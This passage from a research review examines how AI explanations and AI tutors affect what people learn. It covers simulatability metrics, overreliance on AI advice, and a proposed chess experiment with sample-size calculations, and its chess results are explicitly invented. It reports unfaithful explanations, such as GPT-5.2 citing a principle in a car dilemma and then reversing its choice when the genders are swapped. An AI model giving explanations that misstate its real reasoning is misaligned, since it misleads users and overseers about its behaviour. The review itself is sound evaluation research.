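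The 12 AI tutors in the overall comparison ranged from Gemma 4 31B, which cost 7 cents a session, to GPT-5.5 Pro, which cost $21. Average gains ranged from 12.1 to 16.0 points, and differences of that size could easily be due to chance. If solving skill mattered much for teaching at this level, some sign of it should have appeared across such different models, although each average is uncertain by more than two points. Expert ratings were also a poor guide to how much students learned. Experienced tutors clearly preferred some models' lesson plans to others, yet models they ranked low still taught about as well as a human tutor. This is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks that score a tutor's replies without measuring learning.

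Northcutt and colleagues had no group that spent the hour practising alone, so some of the gain may come from practice. They also tested people only immediately afterwards. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, also tested people a week later. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use ordinary ChatGPT and others could use no AI. On a test without help straight afterwards, the group without AI scored 56.3 per cent and the AI group scored 7.2 points higher. A week later, the AI group's lead was 3.9 points.

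An unrestricted chatbot helped these students, whereas a similar one harmed those in the trial by Bastani and colleagues. The difference may be due to what the students asked for. Most of these students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain concepts, and they were still ahead a week later. Those who had it write the essay for them lost their advantage. But students chose how to use it, and only 9 per cent of users, probably fewer than ten people, had it write the essay. Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it.

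Results like these are too scarce to train a tutor on directly. Sakana's teacher learned from about 128,000 scored explanations, while *StudentBench* produced 2,139 usable sessions with AI tutors in two months. For now, researchers can use trials with people to compare a few finished tutors, or to check whether a simulated student's results predict what real students learn.

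## Measuring how much one goal costs the other

A trial with people can show how much a tutor taught them. Developers also have to test a version trained without the explanation objective to find out how much problem-solving ability they gave up to get a good tutor. Few studies do both. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues came close with their series of tutors, but they measured how much the tutors taught a simulated student rather than people.

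### What a fair comparison needs

A developer who wants to measure the tradeoff has to train versions of a system that differ only in how much the training rewards explanation. Five conditions matter:

- All versions start from the same model and use the same computing power. Otherwise the results are hard to compare, like the legibility taxes that Kirchner and colleagues and Kim and Lee measured.
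- The developer tries several weights on the explanation objective. A single weight gives a single point, which may be well below the frontier, where neither goal can improve without a loss on the other.
- The study names its audience, including how skilled they are and how long they have.
- Some of the audience work without an explanation. Otherwise a high score may only mean that the task was easy.
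- The study reports both performance and explanation for every version.

Writing an explanation may affect performance even without training to explain. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which asking a language model to explain itself made its answers worse. A comparison should therefore include a version that gives only answers.

### What each measure can miss

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
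|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Whether people like an explanation and find it clear | Whether it is true or helps them |
| Checking with a time limit | Whether people can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones | Whether they learn anything, or would do better with more time |
| Predicting the system's answers to new cases | Whether people know how the system behaves | Whether the system is right |
| Performance with the explanation | Whether people do better while they have it | Whether they are only copying |
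| Performance after its removal | Whether people have learned something | Help that people need only while they are doing the task |

Ratings take the least effort to collect, but they are probably also the easiest measure to misread. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites experiments in which making people think harder about an AI's advice stopped some of them from trusting it too much, although they liked the system less. A developer who relied on ratings would have dropped the more useful design.

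Time-limited checking, such as the 45-second test of mathematics solutions, is better because each judgement is either right or wrong. But it works only for outputs with a known answer, and it doesn't test what people can do afterwards.

### Predicting the system's next answer

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a system's outputs with the help of its explanations. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested it on questions related to the one the model had explained. In one example, GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because it contains bacon and pork is uncommon in a mostly Muslim country. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

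Let C* be the set of related questions to which the explanation implies an answer. For each question x in the set, h(x) is the answer a reader infers and o(x) is the model's actual answer. The precision of the explanation is the share that match:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x) = o(x)]$$

On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision averaged about 80 per cent. To test whether the measure could detect bad explanations, the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. They also asked people to rate how plausible each explanation was. The ratings barely correlated with precision (about 0.02), although the raters agreed with one another somewhat (about 0.38). Training a model on human approval may therefore do little to make its explanations a better guide to its behaviour.

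A precision of 80 per cent is hard to interpret, because a reader could guess many of the answers without an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline. In their tests, a predictor sees a model's answer about one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and predicts its answer about a similar patient. The predictor does this once without the model's explanation and once with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the two accuracies, the normalised gain is

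$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the explanation removes 6 of every 20 mistakes, and the gain is 0.3. The gains for 18 models ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

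Much of the gain comes from information about the task, which would help a reader predict any competent model. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain fell only slightly, for example from 0.36 to 0.32 for the GPT-5 family. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar pattern in reading comprehension. A Llama model's chain of thought made a judge 24.0 points better at predicting that model's answers, and on average 18.2 points better at predicting other models' answers. Researchers who use simulatability to test whether explanations are faithful should therefore compare them with another model's explanations as well as with no explanation.

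Hong and Roth also found that fluent wording added little. A plain template quoting the sentence that most influenced the model's answer improved predictions by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the most influential evidence as fluent prose, predictions improved by only about two points.

Simulatability suits chess moves because there is only one move to predict. It is harder to apply to free text, such as a summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) points out that an explanation can narrow down the possible outputs but seldom determines the exact words. Simulatability also has a drawback for teaching, because a pupil who can predict a weak engine's blunders understands the engine but won't play well by copying it.

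### Advice that people follow when it is wrong

Measuring people's performance while they have an explanation seems more practical, but two opposite effects can offset each other in the average. Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), with about 100 people in each condition. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommended answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

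On the beer reviews, people were 82 per cent accurate by themselves and the AI was 84 per cent accurate. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw the words that led to its answer reached 88 per cent. Adding an explanation did not make people significantly more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and confidence in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

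Suppose the AI is right with probability q, and people follow right advice with probability a_r and wrong advice with probability a_w. If there are only two possible answers, people's accuracy is

$$q\,a_r + (1-q)(1-a_w)$$

With q at 0.8, a_r at 0.90 and a_w at 0.50, accuracy is 82 per cent. If an explanation raises a_r to 0.95 and a_w to 0.70, accuracy is still 82 per cent, although people follow the AI 90 per cent of the time instead of 82. If the AI were right only half the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy from 70 to about 63 per cent. Average accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI is right in the test, so a study should report a_r and a_w separately.

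The pattern also holds for explanations written by language models. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted a stranger's income or whether a student would pass a course, with advice from GPT-4o. Explanations didn't significantly change accuracy, however persuasive they were. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often than its prediction alone did, and in an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The most persuasive explanations mainly slowed people down.

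*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception. The researchers gave 80 people LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5 that was right 60% of the time.

| Help | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
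| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations made people more willing to follow right advice and better at correcting wrong advice. People also rated these explanations highest, so ratings aren't always misleading. With only 20 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference in accuracy is large.

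The same team got a different result with puzzles in which people complete a visual pattern. Accuracy among 27 participants rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed at 48.8 per cent when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation. People can check an argument about an LSAT question against its text, but a description of a visual pattern may be harder to check.

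Evidence that people can check may help them more than an argument for a conclusion. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were accurate. Those given a language model's explanation worked quickly but trusted it too much and made more mistakes. People who saw relevant passages from the document also worked faster than those who saw the whole document, and did about as well.

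### Taking the explanation away

In all of these advice experiments, a person can get the right answer just by copying the advice. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by giving students explanations during training and withholding them in the test. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues compare this to applicants who study a university's past admission decisions, with or without the committee's reasons, and then predict its decisions on new applications. The value of the reasons is how much they improve the accuracy of those predictions.

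In the main experiments, the teacher was a language model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and highlighted words to explain its verdicts. The students were other models. One kind of explanation was a deliberate cheat that highlighted the first words of a review if the verdict was positive and the next few if it was negative. A student given these highlights during the test could work out every verdict from them. When the test withheld explanations, one student trained on 1,000 reviews agreed with the teacher 82.8 per cent of the time if it had trained with the cheat, 91.5 per cent if it had trained without explanations, and 93.9 per cent if it had trained with the best kind of explanation.

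The researchers then tried the method on 30 people. Each saw 40 reviews with highlighted words, then guessed the model's verdict on 20 more reviews without highlights. People who had seen randomly chosen highlights scored 75 per cent, and those who had seen highlights from two real methods scored 68 and 69 per cent. With about ten people per method, none of the differences was statistically significant.

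These students were learning to imitate the teacher, mistakes included. A chess pupil wants to play better, so a test of chess teaching should use a strong engine to score the pupil's moves, rather than check how well they match the teacher's.

### Models in place of people

Researchers would like to use model students instead of people because models can learn from thousands of examples at little cost. The evidence that this works is mixed. Chen and colleagues measured agreement between judgements using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On the general-knowledge questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as much (0.49) as people agreed with one another (0.50).

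Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used questions of the same type and got a much less encouraging result. They had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised the volunteers' accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, but raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. Over a wider set of questions and models, a strong model judge gained about 15 points from explanations and a weaker one about 30. On the questions that people had answered, a model judge's predictions matched theirs about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

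The studies may have reached different results because they used different tasks. Chen and colleagues asked what an explanation logically implies, and their annotators had to pass an exam first. Hong and Roth asked what the model would answer, so people could also rely on hunches about the model. A language model may be a good substitute for a careful reader but not for an ordinary user.

A model can stand in for people when comparing explanations only if it benefits from the same ones they do, even if its individual answers differ. In the chess trial by Cui and colleagues, the language model o3 failed this test when it gained more from its own advice than from the book's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes common ways to validate simulated participants, such as checking whether raters can tell their responses from human ones. A simulated pupil could pass that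 check and still learn from explanations that confuse real pupils. Developers can reasonably use simulated pupils to train a system and discard weak versions, as long as people test the versions that remain.

### A chess experiment with five weights

A chess experiment could meet all five conditions with existing methods. Researchers would start with a language model connected to a chess network, as in QUEEN, and train five copies on the same positions with the same computing power. The reward would be P + λE, with λ set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1 or 3, a different value for each copy. P is Stockfish's estimate of the winning chance after the recommended move, and E is how much a simulated pupil improves on new positions after reading the explanation. A sixth copy would output only a move, to separate the effect of writing an analysis from the effect of rewarding explanations. Since chance affects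 training, researchers should train each version at least three times.

A match against the version at λ = 0 measures each version's playing strength. The games start from many different openings so that they don't repeat. Between equal opponents, gaining one Elo point raises a player's expected score by about 0.0014 points per game. If half the games are draws, a match of 1,000 games has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 15 Elo points.

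The audience is club players within a stated range of ratings. They study positions with one version's explanations, then solve new positions based on the same ideas without help, both immediately and a week later. For the baseline, they study other positions with only the best move and main line. Their gain is their test score after studying with explanations minus their baseline score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test doesn't use the simulated pupil, because a model trained to help it may have learned to exploit its quirks.

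The results might look like these invented figures:

| λ | Elo points lost | Pupils' gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.085 |

On a plot of Elo loss against pupils' gain, the versions at 0.1, 0.3 and 3 form the frontier. The version at 0 is below it because the one at 0.1 plays equally well and teaches more, and the version at 1 is below it because the one at 0.3 plays and teaches better. Each additional 0.01 of gain lowers Elo by 8 points between 0.1 and 0.3, and by about 87 points between 0.3 and 3. A developer of a coaching program would probably choose 0.3.

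Training with more values of λ would fill in the curve, but a weighted reward can miss parts of the frontier. Suppose one system scores 100 for winning and 0 for explaining, a second scores 45 for each, and a third scores 0 for winning and 100 for explaining. No value of λ gives the second system the highest reward, although neither of the others beats it on both goals. To find such systems, the team could set a minimum playing strength and train for the best explanations a system can give while meeting it.

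### How many pupils it would take

Computers can play thousands of games overnight, so the number of pupils is the main constraint. The trial by Cui and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many the team would need. People's scores rose by 0.076 with o3's advice, and the book's advice beat o3's by 0.018. The paper prints a spread of about 0.125 beside the average scores without defining it. If this is the standard deviation σ between people, the number needed in each of two separate groups to detect a difference δ is

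$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The formula gives about 45 people per group for the gain of 0.076, after a small allowance for estimating the spread, and about 750 per group for the gap of 0.018.

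Fewer people are enough if each takes part in both conditions, as in the trial itself. A strong player tends to score well with either kind of advice, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that advantage. If a person's two scores have a correlation of ρ (rho), the total number needed is

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2\,(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}$$

| Difference | Separate groups, total | Same people, ρ = 0.5 | Same people, ρ = 0.8 |
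|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | 90 | 25 | 10 |
| 0.038 | 340 | 85 | 35 |
| 0.018 | 1,500 | 380 | 150 |

With 30 people and a correlation of 0.5, the trial could reliably detect differences of about 0.064 or more. That sample was large enough to detect the effect of o3's advice but far too small to establish whether the book's advice was better.

The trial's results suggest that skill accounts for some of the spread in scores. Unaided scores averaged 0.396 for players rated up to 800, 0.457 for those rated 801 to 1300, and 0.553 for those rated higher. But scores also varied considerably within each group, partly because ten puzzles are a small sample of anyone's ability. Giving each player more puzzles reduces this noise, but comparing players with themselves doesn't remove it.

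Testing the same people repeatedly is harder when the aim is to teach them than when it is to advise them during a puzzle, because a pupil who has learned about knight forks from one version still knows about them when studying with the next. The team could avoid most of this problem by using six topics, such as forks, pins and rook endings, to match the six conditions (the five weights and the baseline). Each pupil would study each topic under a different condition, and the team would vary which topic goes with which condition from pupil to pupil. Some skills, such as looking for the opponent's best reply, would still carry over and make the versions look more alike than they are.

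Pupils will also probably do worse from memory than with the explanation on the screen. If the gain were half as large, at 0.038, the experiment would need about 85 pupils at a correlation of 0.5. Comparing each of the five weights with the baseline makes a false result by chance more likely, and a standard correction for this raises the number to about 130. That is far fewer than the 2,383 people in *StudentBench*, but it would still be too few to distinguish versions whose gains differ by only 0.005, like those at weights of 0.3 and 1 in the invented results.
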